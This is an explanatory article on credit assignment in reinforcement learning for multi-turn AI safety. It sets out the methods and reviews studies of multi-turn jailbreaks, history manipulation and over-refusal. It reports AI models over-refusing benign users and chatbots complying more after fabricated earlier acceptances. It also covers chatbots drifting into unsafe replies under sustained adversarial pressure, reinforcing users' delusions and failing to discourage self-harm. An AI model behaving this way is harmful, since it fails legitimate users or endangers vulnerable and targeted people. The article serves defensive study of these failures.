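# Temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning for multi-turn conversational safety

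## What does it mean to assign credit over time in a conversation?

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which of several earlier actions was responsible for a later outcome, good or bad. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour the behaviour that earns more. Developers use reinforcement learning as part of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Assigning credit is easy when the model gives a single answer to a single question. It is harder in a conversation, because an early reply can affect what the user asks later and any harm often shows only at the end.

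Suppose a user and a model have a five-turn conversation, where a turn is one user message and the model's complete reply. The user asks how location sharing works on a family phone plan, and the model explains. At turn two, the user wants to switch it on for a second phone, and the model gives the steps without asking whose phone it is. They settle details in turns three and four. At turn five, the user asks how to keep the sharing hidden from the former partner who carries that phone, and the model helps with that too. The fifth reply is clearly wrong, but asking at turn two who owned the phone might have changed the rest of the conversation. If training assigns one bad score to the whole conversation, that score alone doesn't show which of the five replies should change.

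### Where the term comes from

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, raised the problem with games such as chess and checkers in mind. A game ends in a win or a loss, and a learning program has to divide the credit for that result among the many decisions that led to it. The simplest scheme is to divide it evenly, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this would work only where the decisions are largely independent of one another. He gave as one cautionary example a system built by Friedberg to produce short computer programs, which reinforced individual instructions whenever the whole program succeeded. On very simple problems, it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

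The full phrase is the title of Sutton's (1984) doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. The word "temporal" distinguishes the problem from the structural one of working out how much each internal parameter of a neural network contributed. Barto (1995), Sutton's supervisor, explained in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* that feedback at any moment generally reflects everything the system has done so far, not only its latest action. The same line of work produced temporal-difference learning, which Sutton (1988) proposed in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. In this method, a program learns from the gap between one prediction and the next.

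The definition of "credit" is still not fully settled after sixty years. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collected six paraphrases of Minsky's question from recent papers and found that they agree informally, but it does not give a definitive answer on what the quantity should be. A workable definition is the share of a later outcome that one attributes to an earlier action. The formulas below calculate that share in different ways and can give different results.

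### A conversation as a decision process

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, and a reward. *Robust Critics* (2026), a paper on defending language models against attacks spread over several turns, fits a conversation into this frame. The state $s_t$ is the whole conversation so far, up to and including the user's latest message. The action $a_t$ is the model's full reply. The user then writes a new message $u_{t+1}$, and the next state is the three strung together:

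$$s_{t+1} = (s_t,\ a_t,\ u_{t+1})$$

The defender is the model in training, and its policy $\pi$ gives a probability to every possible reply in every state. A trajectory is a whole conversation.

Appending text in that formula involves no chance, so the only uncertainty is what the user writes next, which depends on the model's reply. This dependence holds for an adaptive user, real or simulated, but not for a scripted user, whose messages the experimenters fixed in advance. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) uses the same construction outside safety. A simulated user with a hidden profile answers the model turn by turn, and the conversation ends when that user accepts or rejects an offer.

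*PRIME* (2026), a paper on agents that serve users over several turns, points out that when the state includes the whole history, the number of possible states grows without bound as the conversation lengthens. Two conversations hardly ever pass through the same state word for word, so a learner cannot look up past outcomes from that exact state and has to generalise from similar conversations.

An MDP also assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next, but a transcript doesn't. Three different people could open with the question about location sharing. One is an ordinary user, such as a parent setting up a child's phone. Another wants to follow a former partner. A third is at risk, perhaps someone who suspects that her partner is tracking her and wants to understand the setting before she confronts him. Their messages can match for several turns even though they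 need different replies. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the learner never sees part of the true state and has to infer it from the history. In *Robust Critics* the hidden part is whether the defender's partner is benign or adversarial, and the defender has to revise its estimate at each turn.

That two-way division leaves out the person at risk, who fits neither category well. With a malicious user, the bad outcome is harmful help, and the attack success rate measures how often it occurs. With an ordinary user, the typical failure is over-refusal, where the model turns down a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Both failures are possible with a person at risk, and a cold first reply may also end the conversation, leaving no later turn in which to repair the mistake. A reward that penalises only harmful help will give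 credit to replies that fail ordinary users and people at risk.

Researchers also disagree on how the hidden part of the state behaves. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) defines the state as the visible history paired with the user's unseen goal. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains a model to ask clarifying questions, defines the state as the user's intent alone, fixed throughout the conversation, and treats the transcript as an observation of it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the intent changes from turn to turn. These three papers deal with helpfulness, where the choice is mostly a modelling convenience, but it matters more for safety. An early reply can at best reveal a fixed intent or limit what a malicious user gets, but if intent can change, the reply may also affect what the user wants.

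Hidden intent makes credit noisy, and in some cases no amount of logged text is enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang (2026) constructs such a case in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models. In a conversational version, an unseen fact about each user determines which of two replies the model gave, and every logged conversation ended well. It is possible that the first reply would have worked for every user and the second would have failed half of them, or the reverse. The logs would be identical either way, because they never record what would have happened to the same user after the other reply.

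Assigning credit also requires choosing what counts as one action. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and one can treat each token as a separate action. Zhang describes this token-level process for single answers to reasoning problems: the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each new token extends it. At the turn level, each action is a complete reply, and the user speaks between actions. Five replies of 300 tokens are therefore 1,500 actions at the token level and five at the turn level. One can then ask which turn mattered and which tokens within that turn mattered. For conversational safety, the question about turns is the one that involves the user.

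### Reward, return, value and advantage

A reward is a number that scores what happened. An outcome reward scores the whole conversation and is given at the end, and a turn-level reward scores an individual turn. The other quantities are defined in terms of rewards. The definitions follow Pignatelli and colleagues, except that the return has the symbol $G$ and the advantage is written as Zhang writes it.

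| Quantity | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $r_t$ | The score at turn $t$; with an outcome reward only, zero until the last turn |
| Discount | $\gamma$, between 0 and 1 | The fraction of its worth that a reward keeps for each turn of delay |
| Return | $G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$ | All the reward from turn $t$ to the last turn $T$, with later rewards possibly counting for less |
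| Value | $V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ | How well conversations tend to go from this point |
| Action value | $Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$ | How well they tend to go if the model gives this reply now and follows its policy afterwards |
| Advantage | $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ | How much better this reply is than the policy's average reply here |

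The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything left to chance, here the model's later replies and the user's messages. Nobody knows these averages exactly. A learned estimate of them is called a value function, or critic.

Some invented figures show how action values, state values and advantages are related. Suppose a conversation earns +1 if it ends safely and usefully and −1 if it ends in harmful help, with no discounting. At turn two of the phone example, the model asks whose phone it is half the time, and 10% of those conversations end in harm. The other half of the time it gives the steps straight away, and 50% of those conversations end in harm. The action value of asking is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and that of answering straight away is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The value of the state is the average of the two, 0.4, so asking has an advantage of +0.4 and answering straight away has an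 advantage of −0.4. The reply at turn two therefore gets its own credit, even though nothing harmful happened at that turn.

Those percentages depend on the mix of users in the training set. The model has only the transcript, so the value at turn two is an average over the kinds of people who might have written the user's messages, weighted by how often each kind appears in training. The advantage of asking a question goes up if many of those users are stalkers, but it may vanish if most are parents, or turn negative if the reward also counts the annoyance of a needless question.

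The discount also affects how much credit each turn receives. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 1 at turn five counts for about 0.66 in the return from turn one, so it penalizes the first reply less than the last. Since conversations are finite, *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization* sets the discount to 1, so the final reward counts in full at every turn.

### How training uses these quantities

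Most of the methods in this field are policy gradient methods. They let the model hold conversations, estimate an advantage for each action, and then adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so. In symbols, the direction of the adjustment is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

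where $J$ is the expected return. All the credit assignment sits in $A_t$. A procedure that gets $A_t$ wrong will push hard in the wrong direction, with the same confidence as in the right one.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. It computes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective. In its usual form, PPO trains a critic alongside the policy and uses it to compute the advantages, so whether an early reply gets sensible credit depends largely on how good the critic is.

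Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If eight conversations start from the same opening message, with six ending safely at +1 and two ending in harm at −1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each harmful conversation then gets an advantage of roughly −1.7 and each safe one about +0.6. In the basic version, every token in a conversation gets that conversation's advantage, so an innocent explanation at turn one gets the same −1.7 as the harmful reply at turn five. This is a modern form of Minsky's even split, and Zhang judges it a crude approximation that still works for shorter trajectories.

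Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, instead of on scores. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. In its original form, DPO requires neither a separate reward model nor new conversations during training. In dialogue, the choice of what to pair determines how credit is assigned. A preference between two replies to the same history applies to that one turn, whereas a preference between two whole conversations does not identify which turn made the difference.

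### Scoring each reply as if nothing followed

One way to avoid the problem is to treat each reply as a separate decision. The model sees the conversation history, gives a reply and receives a score for it, and the episode ends. This setup is called a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, where each pull of the lever gives one payoff. According to Zhang, early training on human feedback used single responses of around 500 tokens, so there were no later turns to consider.

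A bandit-trained defender receives the whole conversation history as context, so it can learn to refuse at turn five because of what the user wrote at turn three. But it has no reason to learn to reply differently at turn two because of what would follow at turn five. In the phone example, a judge who sees only the second turn may find both candidate replies harmless and may even prefer the direct one as more helpful. The judge's score does not reflect the difference of 0.8 in action value.

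The bandit treatment amounts to setting the discount factor to zero, so the return is just the immediate reward. Barto uses Paul Werbos's terms for the difference: learning from immediate reward alone has a tactical objective, while learning that counts later consequences has a strategic one. A purely tactical learner can reduce its later rewards by taking a small one now. But Barto also explains that if a critic can predict the later rewards, its prediction can become part of the immediate score, and a learner that maximises this combined score one step at a time is pursuing the long-term objective. Whether it is a mistake to train one turn at a time therefore depends on whether the score for a turn includes an estimate of what the reply will lead to.

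The plain bandit treatment loses nothing when replies have no influence on what comes next. If the user would have written the same message at turn five whatever the model had answered before, and the model could handle that message equally well after any history, then the best policy is to give the best reply at each turn and ignore the other turns.

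## How can a reply at turn one determine the threat at turn five?

A reply at turn one can affect turn five in four ways. It stays in the transcript, which the model reads before writing every later reply. The user also reads it before deciding what to write next. It may contain information that the user would otherwise have to ask for later. It can also prompt the user to reveal the reason for the request, or fail to. If the reply has none of these effects, training a defender one turn at a time has no disadvantage.

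### A five-turn example

This example and its numbers are invented. A user first asks how to turn on location sharing for a second phone. The user is benign with probability 0.9 and malicious with probability 0.1. The model receives a reward only at turn five, with +1 for helping a benign user, −10 for harmful help and 0 otherwise. At turn one, the model can answer in full, ask what the sharing is for, or refuse. It then follows the same policy whichever it chose.

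| Reply at turn one | Benign users helped by turn five | Malicious users who get harmful help | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.9 × 0.95 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.455 |
| Ask the purpose | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.90 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.71 |
| Refuse | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.30 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.25 |

As in the earlier phone example, a grader who sees only the one turn will prefer the full answer, but asking a question is better over the whole conversation. A few benign users don't get the help they wanted when the model asks, but asking prevents three quarters of the harmful outcomes. Refusing prevents nearly all of them but still has the lowest value, because 70% of the benign users go without help.

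The ranking again depends on the mix of users. With the other figures unchanged, answering in full is best if fewer than about 1.6% of users are malicious, asking is best between about 1.6% and 43%, and refusing is best above that. A training set in which half the conversations are attacks would therefore teach the model to refuse at turn one, even if nearly all the people who later use it are benign.

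The example assumes that the choice at turn one changes the percentages in the middle columns. Whether it does in practice depends on the four effects, each of which can fail.

### The model's own reply becomes context

By turn five the transcript contains four of the model's own replies, and models tend to continue patterns in the text. If the model readily gave the steps the user asked for at turn one, the transcript shows an assistant that complies, so another compliant answer is likely. A question or a refusal at turn one sets a different pattern.

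Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, isolated the effect of earlier replies by changing only those replies and keeping the final request fixed. They tested eight models on cybersecurity questions. Before each request, they placed two fabricated assistant replies that either accepted or refused an earlier copy of it. On ambiguous requests, the models complied 81.0% of the time after the acceptances, 57.8% after the refusals, and 75.3% with no history. Acceptance of an unrelated task also produced more compliance than refusal did, so the topic alone doesn't explain the gap. After a fabricated refusal, the models still complied with 397 out of 400 clearly benign requests.

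*IHDec* (2026), a paper on keeping models to their developers' standing instructions, removed the pattern by replacing every earlier assistant reply with the same neutral filler sentence. The models then followed those instructions more reliably.

The effect may weaken as models improve. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which measured accuracy on long tasks rather than safety, found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and that larger models are no less prone to this. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. It's unclear whether this carries over to refusals. Yang and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven complied more after acceptance than after refusal.

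The effect also depends on whether the early reply is still in the model's context and whether the later message relates to it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that 36.4% of user turns after the first in real chat logs made sense without any of the earlier conversation. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often left the quality of the next answer unchanged. They did not measure safety, and a one-sentence summary may well record that the model agreed to help. Still, a product that drops or condenses old replies probably weakens any influence they had.

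### The user adapts to the reply

The reply at turn one also helps determine which request the model will face at turn five. A user who receives the steps can move on to the next request. If the model asks whose phone it is, the user has to answer, dodge the question or leave. After a refusal, a benign user may explain, argue or give up, while a malicious one may come back with a different story.

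A refusal can affect later turns in ways that a score for the refusal alone would not measure. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users either escalate or stop interacting.

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated benign users whose opening question looked harmful. When the users then explained their purpose, the 14 models eventually supplied 37% to 75% of the information the users needed. When the users only pushed back, reworded the request or filled time, the range was 15% to 50%. How much of the needed information a misunderstood user gets therefore depends heavily on what the user does after the first reply.

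This benchmark cannot show whether the first reply changes what the user does, because Zheng and colleagues fixed the sequence of user moves in advance (for example, an explanation followed by a complaint). A language model adapted only the wording to the conversation. A real user might be less likely to explain after a cold refusal than after a polite question, and the credit for turn one should include that difference.

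The same study also contains evidence against the assumption, in the example above, that refusing at turn one keeps harm very low. When the user's clarification was benign, conversations that opened with a hard refusal ended up about as harmful as those that opened with substantial help, at 3.0 to 3.3 on a five-point scale. If the same held for malicious users, an early refusal would do little to reduce harm. I would not put too much weight on this result, though.

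All the simulated users were benign. Each conversation is scored by its worst turn, so its score can only stay the same or rise as turns accumulate. In a regression in the same paper, a safer first reply predicted a safer conversation.

A scripted user doesn't adapt to the model's replies. It won't answer a clarifying question, and it may ask again for steps it already has. Early replies can then affect the outcome only through the model's reading of the transcript at later turns. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its defender with both scripted and adaptive users. Two of its seven sets of multi-turn attacks replay fixed messages, and the other five adapt to each reply.

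Replayed conversations are also a problem because the user's messages were originally written in reply to a different model. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for how well models keep track of a user's situation, found that reusing such conversations could raise or lower scores substantially, depending on which model had produced them. Models also scored 7.0 points higher when fixed templates supplied the user's information than when a simulated user reacted to their replies, which *TurnFlow* attributes to the templates making the task easier.

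### Earlier answers shrink the remaining request

A harmful project often needs several pieces of information. If the model supplies some of them early, the user only has to ask for the rest, which may look ordinary. In the phone example, once sharing is on, the user might only need to ask about notification settings, which many people do for harmless reasons.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) states the difference formally. A conversation contains direct harm if a single message expresses a harmful intent by itself. In the harder case, no message does so alone, but some set $I$ of the messages $c_1, \ldots, c_t$ does so jointly:

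$$\bigcup_{i \in I} c_i \models h$$

Here $h$ is a harmful intent and $\models$ means "entails". In this case, a filter that reads one message at a time finds nothing to flag.

The harm in an answer also depends on what the user already knows. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) starts with what an adversary believes about the answer to a dangerous question, then considers how much a set of questions and answers improves that belief. The risk of each answer is what it adds to the adversary's existing knowledge, so the same reply at turn five can be harmless in one conversation and complete a harmful project in another.

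Blame is hard to divide when several replies contribute to a harm. If a project needs five pieces and each of five replies supplies one, withholding any of them would have prevented the harm, so one could blame any of the five for all of it. The turn at which the failure becomes visible doesn't show how to divide the blame either. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) labels each harmful conversation in its training data with the turn of first failure. To build harmless versions of these conversations, however, it uses one language model to find the turns that support the failure and a second to rewrite them.

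An experiment in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) fits this account. A simulated adversary pursued one harmful goal through a long conversation. As the conversation went on, a safety classifier generally rated more of the adversary's messages as safe but fewer of the defender's replies as safe. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have become safer too. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that history matters, but they caution that the classifier may have missed harmful aims behind indirect wording. The experiment used only two harmful prompts and three models, and it can't show whether the replies became less safe because later requests needed less or because the model copied its own earlier concessions.

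An early answer adds little to the later threat if the user could easily have found the same information elsewhere. A gradual approach can also reveal the user's aim. When Yang and colleagues led up to a request step by step, compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, with drops in six of the eight models. Among the replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that still complied. But their dialogues kept the original request in the conversation, so they are a weak test of what happens when the user conceals the aim.

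### The reply decides what the model learns

A full answer at turn one reveals little about the user, since benign and malicious users would probably both accept it and continue. A question can reveal more if the two groups tend to answer it differently.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of users are malicious, and that 80% of benign users and 40% of malicious ones give a specific purpose that fits the request, while the rest are evasive. By Bayes' rule, a fitting answer lowers the probability of malice from 10% to about 5%, and an evasive one raises it to 25%.

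This information is useful only if it changes what the model does. Suppose the rewards are those in the example, the model must either help or decline at turn five, and helping a malicious user always does harm. Helping everyone gives an average reward of 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.1, so without further information the model does better to decline every request and get 0. If it asks a question first and helps only the users who give a fitting answer, the average rises to 0.72 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.32, even though the question helps nobody when it is asked.

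*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes written policies with much the same condition. Under these policies, the model should ask one question when missing context could change whether it should answer or refuse. If the request is clearly safe or clearly harmful, it should act without asking.

Asking about purpose has no benefit if malicious users can invent a purpose as convincingly as benign users can state one. If 80% of both groups give a fitting answer, the probability of malice stays at 10% and the question has only taken up time. If the model can still ask at turn five, before it has revealed anything harmful, the only benefit of asking at turn one is whatever it prevents in between.

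Asking users to explain a request may even make a model do worse if it becomes less cautious after any explanation. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, the share of conversations with a harmful reply rose for all 14 models once users explained themselves. It rose by 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B. These users were benign, but a malicious user could give the same explanation.

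### Risk over a whole conversation

Because of these effects, the model's policy helps to determine which histories it will meet later. Li and colleagues include this in a quantity they call expected trajectory risk. In the notation used so far, it is

$$\mathcal{R}_T(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_\pi^t,\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a_t \text{ is unsafe given } s_t\}\big]$$

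The term in brackets is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one, so the sum is the expected number of unsafe replies in $T$ turns. Here $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of histories at turn $t$ when policy $\pi$ replies. The policy therefore affects the sum both by choosing a reply to each history and by influencing which histories occur.

Trajectory risk is a count, so it can exceed 1. It is never lower than the probability of at least one unsafe reply, which Li and colleagues use as their attack success rate. Neither measures over-refusal. In the five-turn example, harm occurs in 4% of conversations after a full answer, 1% after a question and 0.2% after a refusal. Minimising harm alone would therefore select the refusal, even though it has the lowest action value of the three.

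In a proposition about what they call trajectory fragility, Li and colleagues then prove that two policies can have the same training loss on single prompts while their trajectory risks differ by $T$, the largest difference possible. The proof relies on the training set being finite, so an opening message can be longer than any prompt in it. Every later history contains that message, so no history in the conversation matches a training prompt. Two policies can behave identically on the training prompts while, on all other inputs, one always replies safely and the other never does. Their training losses are equal, but over five turns of this conversation the first gives no unsafe replies and the second gives five.

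These policies are deliberately extreme. A real network that learns to refuse short harmful requests usually carries some of that behaviour into longer conversations, so the proof shows only that safety there isn't guaranteed. It also applies to any method that trains on finitely many contexts, including the one Li and colleagues propose, as they acknowledge. Their experiments show a milder version of the problem. Five of the seven rival methods, all trained on single prompts, raised Llama-3.1-8B's average multi-turn attack success rate.

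The proposition also gives a lower bound on how risk builds up with length. If the model has at least a probability $p$ of failing at each turn, given that it hasn't failed yet, then

$$P(\text{at least one failure in } T \text{ turns}) \ge 1 - (1-p)^T$$

At 5% per turn, the bound is 22.6% over five turns and about 64% over twenty. The 5% has to hold at every turn, but the turns need not be independent. The 5% would not hold if the user gave up after a refusal, or if the model became more likely to refuse as the request unfolded.

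This formula gives the same 22.6% for five strangers who each ask one question, even though no reply influences any other. Growing risk in longer conversations is therefore not evidence that early replies affect later ones, and a developer could reduce that risk by making each reply safer on its own.

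## What evidence shows that early turns change later safety?

People often conflate three claims: that models fail more often in long conversations, that they fail because of what the conversation already contains, whoever wrote it, and that they fail because of their own earlier replies. Only the third is a reason to give credit to early replies. If the user's messages alone cause the failures, or if a longer conversation just gives the user more attempts, a better first reply will help only if it changes what the user does next.

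### Do models fail more in long conversations?

Many conversations that start safely become unsafe under sustained pressure. Salmani and Lewis measured the share of safe replies at each point in conversations where a simulated adversary pursued a single harmful goal. Depending on the model and the prompt, the share was 85% to 100% at the first reply, 38% to 61% at the sixth, and 15% to 44% at the fifty-first. The figures for the fifty-first reply come from 2,500 conversations for each model and prompt. However, the three models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B) are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and a single automated classifier scored every reply.

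Results also depend heavily on the test. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured two small models on five sets of multi-turn attacks before any extra training. On average, Llama-3.1-8B stayed safe 59.9% of the time and Qwen3-8B 46.1%, but Llama's rate was 84.9% on one set and 38.0% on another. A multi-turn rate on its own doesn't show how much of the failure comes from spreading a request over several turns.

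Longer conversations can also make a model more cautious. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models told to play a character initially answered more harmful queries than models without one. They refused more of these queries as the conversation went on, moving closer to the refusal rate of the models without a character. In conversations about the character itself, they also refused more benign queries.

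### More turns also mean more attempts

If each turn has a 5% risk of failure, the earlier formula gives a 22.6% risk of at least one failure over five turns, even if no reply influences another. A benchmark that compares one prompt with "any failure in five turns" would then show attack success rising more than fourfold.

Repeated attempts alone can't fully explain the decline that Salmani and Lewis found, because they scored each turn separately. If every attempt had the same chance of getting an unsafe reply, the share of safe replies would stay flat across turns. For GPT-OSS-20B on a medical prompt, that share fell from 90% to 28%.

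But an adversary who reads each refusal can adjust the next message, so the fiftieth attempt may be better than the first. Salmani and Lewis also kept each conversation going after its first unsafe reply, so a conversation that had already produced one could add another at every later turn.

The bias can also go in the other direction. If one refusal makes the next more likely, five attempts in the same conversation will succeed less often than five in separate conversations. A conversation could then have fewer failures than the formula for independent attempts predicts, even though earlier turns strongly affect later ones.

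A simpler approach is to vary only the conversation before a fixed message and score the one reply to that message. Every condition then has the same number of attempts.

### Conversations with vulnerable users

Safeguards can fail without an attacker. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges, which is a particular concern when the user is in distress. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also publicly discussed the difficulty of keeping a model safe over a whole conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes an audit of nine chatbots with simulated vulnerable users, in which risk usually built up over several turns rather than coming from one catastrophic reply.

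These findings don't identify the cause. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) came closer in *DelusionEval*, which used real transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusions, from using chatbots. The researchers cut the transcripts into 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages. For each user message in an excerpt, they gave a model the original conversation up to that point and scored its reply. Each later prompt also used the original transcript, so the model never saw its own earlier answers.

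To test the effect of length, they ran GPT-5.4 on each excerpt with up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation placed before it. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time without the extra messages and 41.1% of the time with 350 of them. Having more chances to fail can't explain the increase, because each score covers only one reply.

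The sample of conversations may account for part of this result. Only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages could supply the longer version, and those may have been more troubled. The self-harm measure also rests on just 40 excerpts from six people. Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis on a constant set of excerpts for delusional behaviour and discouraging violence, but those are different measures from self-harm.

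They also tried to separate the length of the history from the quality of the earlier replies, using a regression:

$$y = \alpha + \beta_d\,\frac{N}{100} + \beta_p\,\frac{p^{\text{prior}}}{0.1} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the new reply shows a given behaviour and 0 if not, $N$ is the number of extra messages, and $p^{\text{prior}}$ is the share of earlier chatbot replies that showed the same behaviour. With that share held constant, each extra 100 messages was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, and a fall of about 4 points in discouragement of harm. The number of extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or actively facilitating harm.

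So the length of the history seems to matter even when earlier replies were no worse. But most of those replies came from GPT-4o, not the model under test. The result shows how a model responds to a history it is given, but provides little evidence about whether GPT-5.4's own first replies would have led to the same behavior.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same script of 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The simulated user moved gradually from odd experiences into psychosis, and four trained raters judged when each model began to treat this as a clinical problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 began on day 3, Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on day 6. Six models began on day 21 or later, and four never did, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

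One conversation per model is not enough to show that a good start leads to a good finish. A model that recognises a crisis early may simply be better at recognising crises. Claude Opus 4.1 went along with the user for twenty days and then stopped almost overnight, so its earlier replies had not prevented the change. The user's messages had grown more alarming by then, which probably contributed.

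In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models at different points in one long simulated conversation with a user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, they compared replies at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116, and GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest. Sterna and colleagues take the study as evidence that accumulated context distinguishes models from one another. However, because the study used only one conversation, it can't separate the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of its content.

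Another problem with comparing long and short conversations between real people and chatbots is that early replies may affect length. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations in which chatbots used certain tactics were twice as long as those without them. The tactics may have kept people talking, or longer conversations may just have given chatbots more chances to use them. An early reply could therefore have caused a failure late in a long conversation, but comparing conversations by length can't establish that.

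### Changing the history while keeping the request

Researchers can test whether the content of earlier turns matters by editing it directly. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, includes 60 pairs of conversations that differ in only one earlier user message. In one pair, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user has said that the vehicle is 2.26 metres high in one version and 2.00 metres high in the other. The final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies are identical.

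| Model | Went along with the plan when it was risky | Went along when the risk was gone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

A single earlier message therefore changed the rate by 64 to 72 percentage points, with the number of turns held equal. Claude Opus 5.5 classified all the replies, including its own, but lenient grading is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The influence of history is desirable here, since a model should remember the vehicle's height.

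Earlier turns can also contribute to unsafe replies. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) starts with conversations that ended in an unsafe reply and uses a program to find the user's words that contributed most to that reply. Deleting these words, 15% of the user's total, made 84.3% of the final replies safe, far more than random deletion did. Some of the deleted words may have come from the final request, so the figure may overstate what the earlier turns contributed.

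Both experiments edit only the user's words. They show that a model should read the whole conversation carefully before it answers at turn five. Even a defender trained one turn at a time could learn to do that.

### Changing only what the model said

The most direct safety evidence is still the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which models complied about 23 points more often after fabricated acceptances than after fabricated refusals. The user's messages were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the assistant's earlier replies. But each fabricated reply answered an earlier copy of the final request. In real conversations, early replies usually concern milder requests, so their effect may be smaller.

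Studies of ordinary tasks have used the models' real replies. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, such as writing code. Performance was 39% lower on average when models received the instructions piece by piece over several turns than when they received them all at once. Laban and colleagues found that models made assumptions in early turns, attempted a full answer too soon and then relied on it too much.

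*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes this explanation. It attributes the lost performance to simulated users who never corrected the model's wrong assumptions, and reports that rewriting the user's input recovered much of the loss. This is a fair objection for everyday help, since most people would tell the model it had misunderstood them. It is weaker for safety, because a malicious user has no reason to correct an assumption that is too charitable.

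Unlike the previous two studies, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind *TRACE*, changed the model's earlier replies. It used the same tasks and tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The study kept every user message from finished conversations, replaced each earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

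Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 when a short filler replaced the original reply. In a subset of 264, the gain was 0.069 with the short filler and 0.068 when the filler was repeated to match the original reply's length, so the gain didn't come from a shorter transcript.

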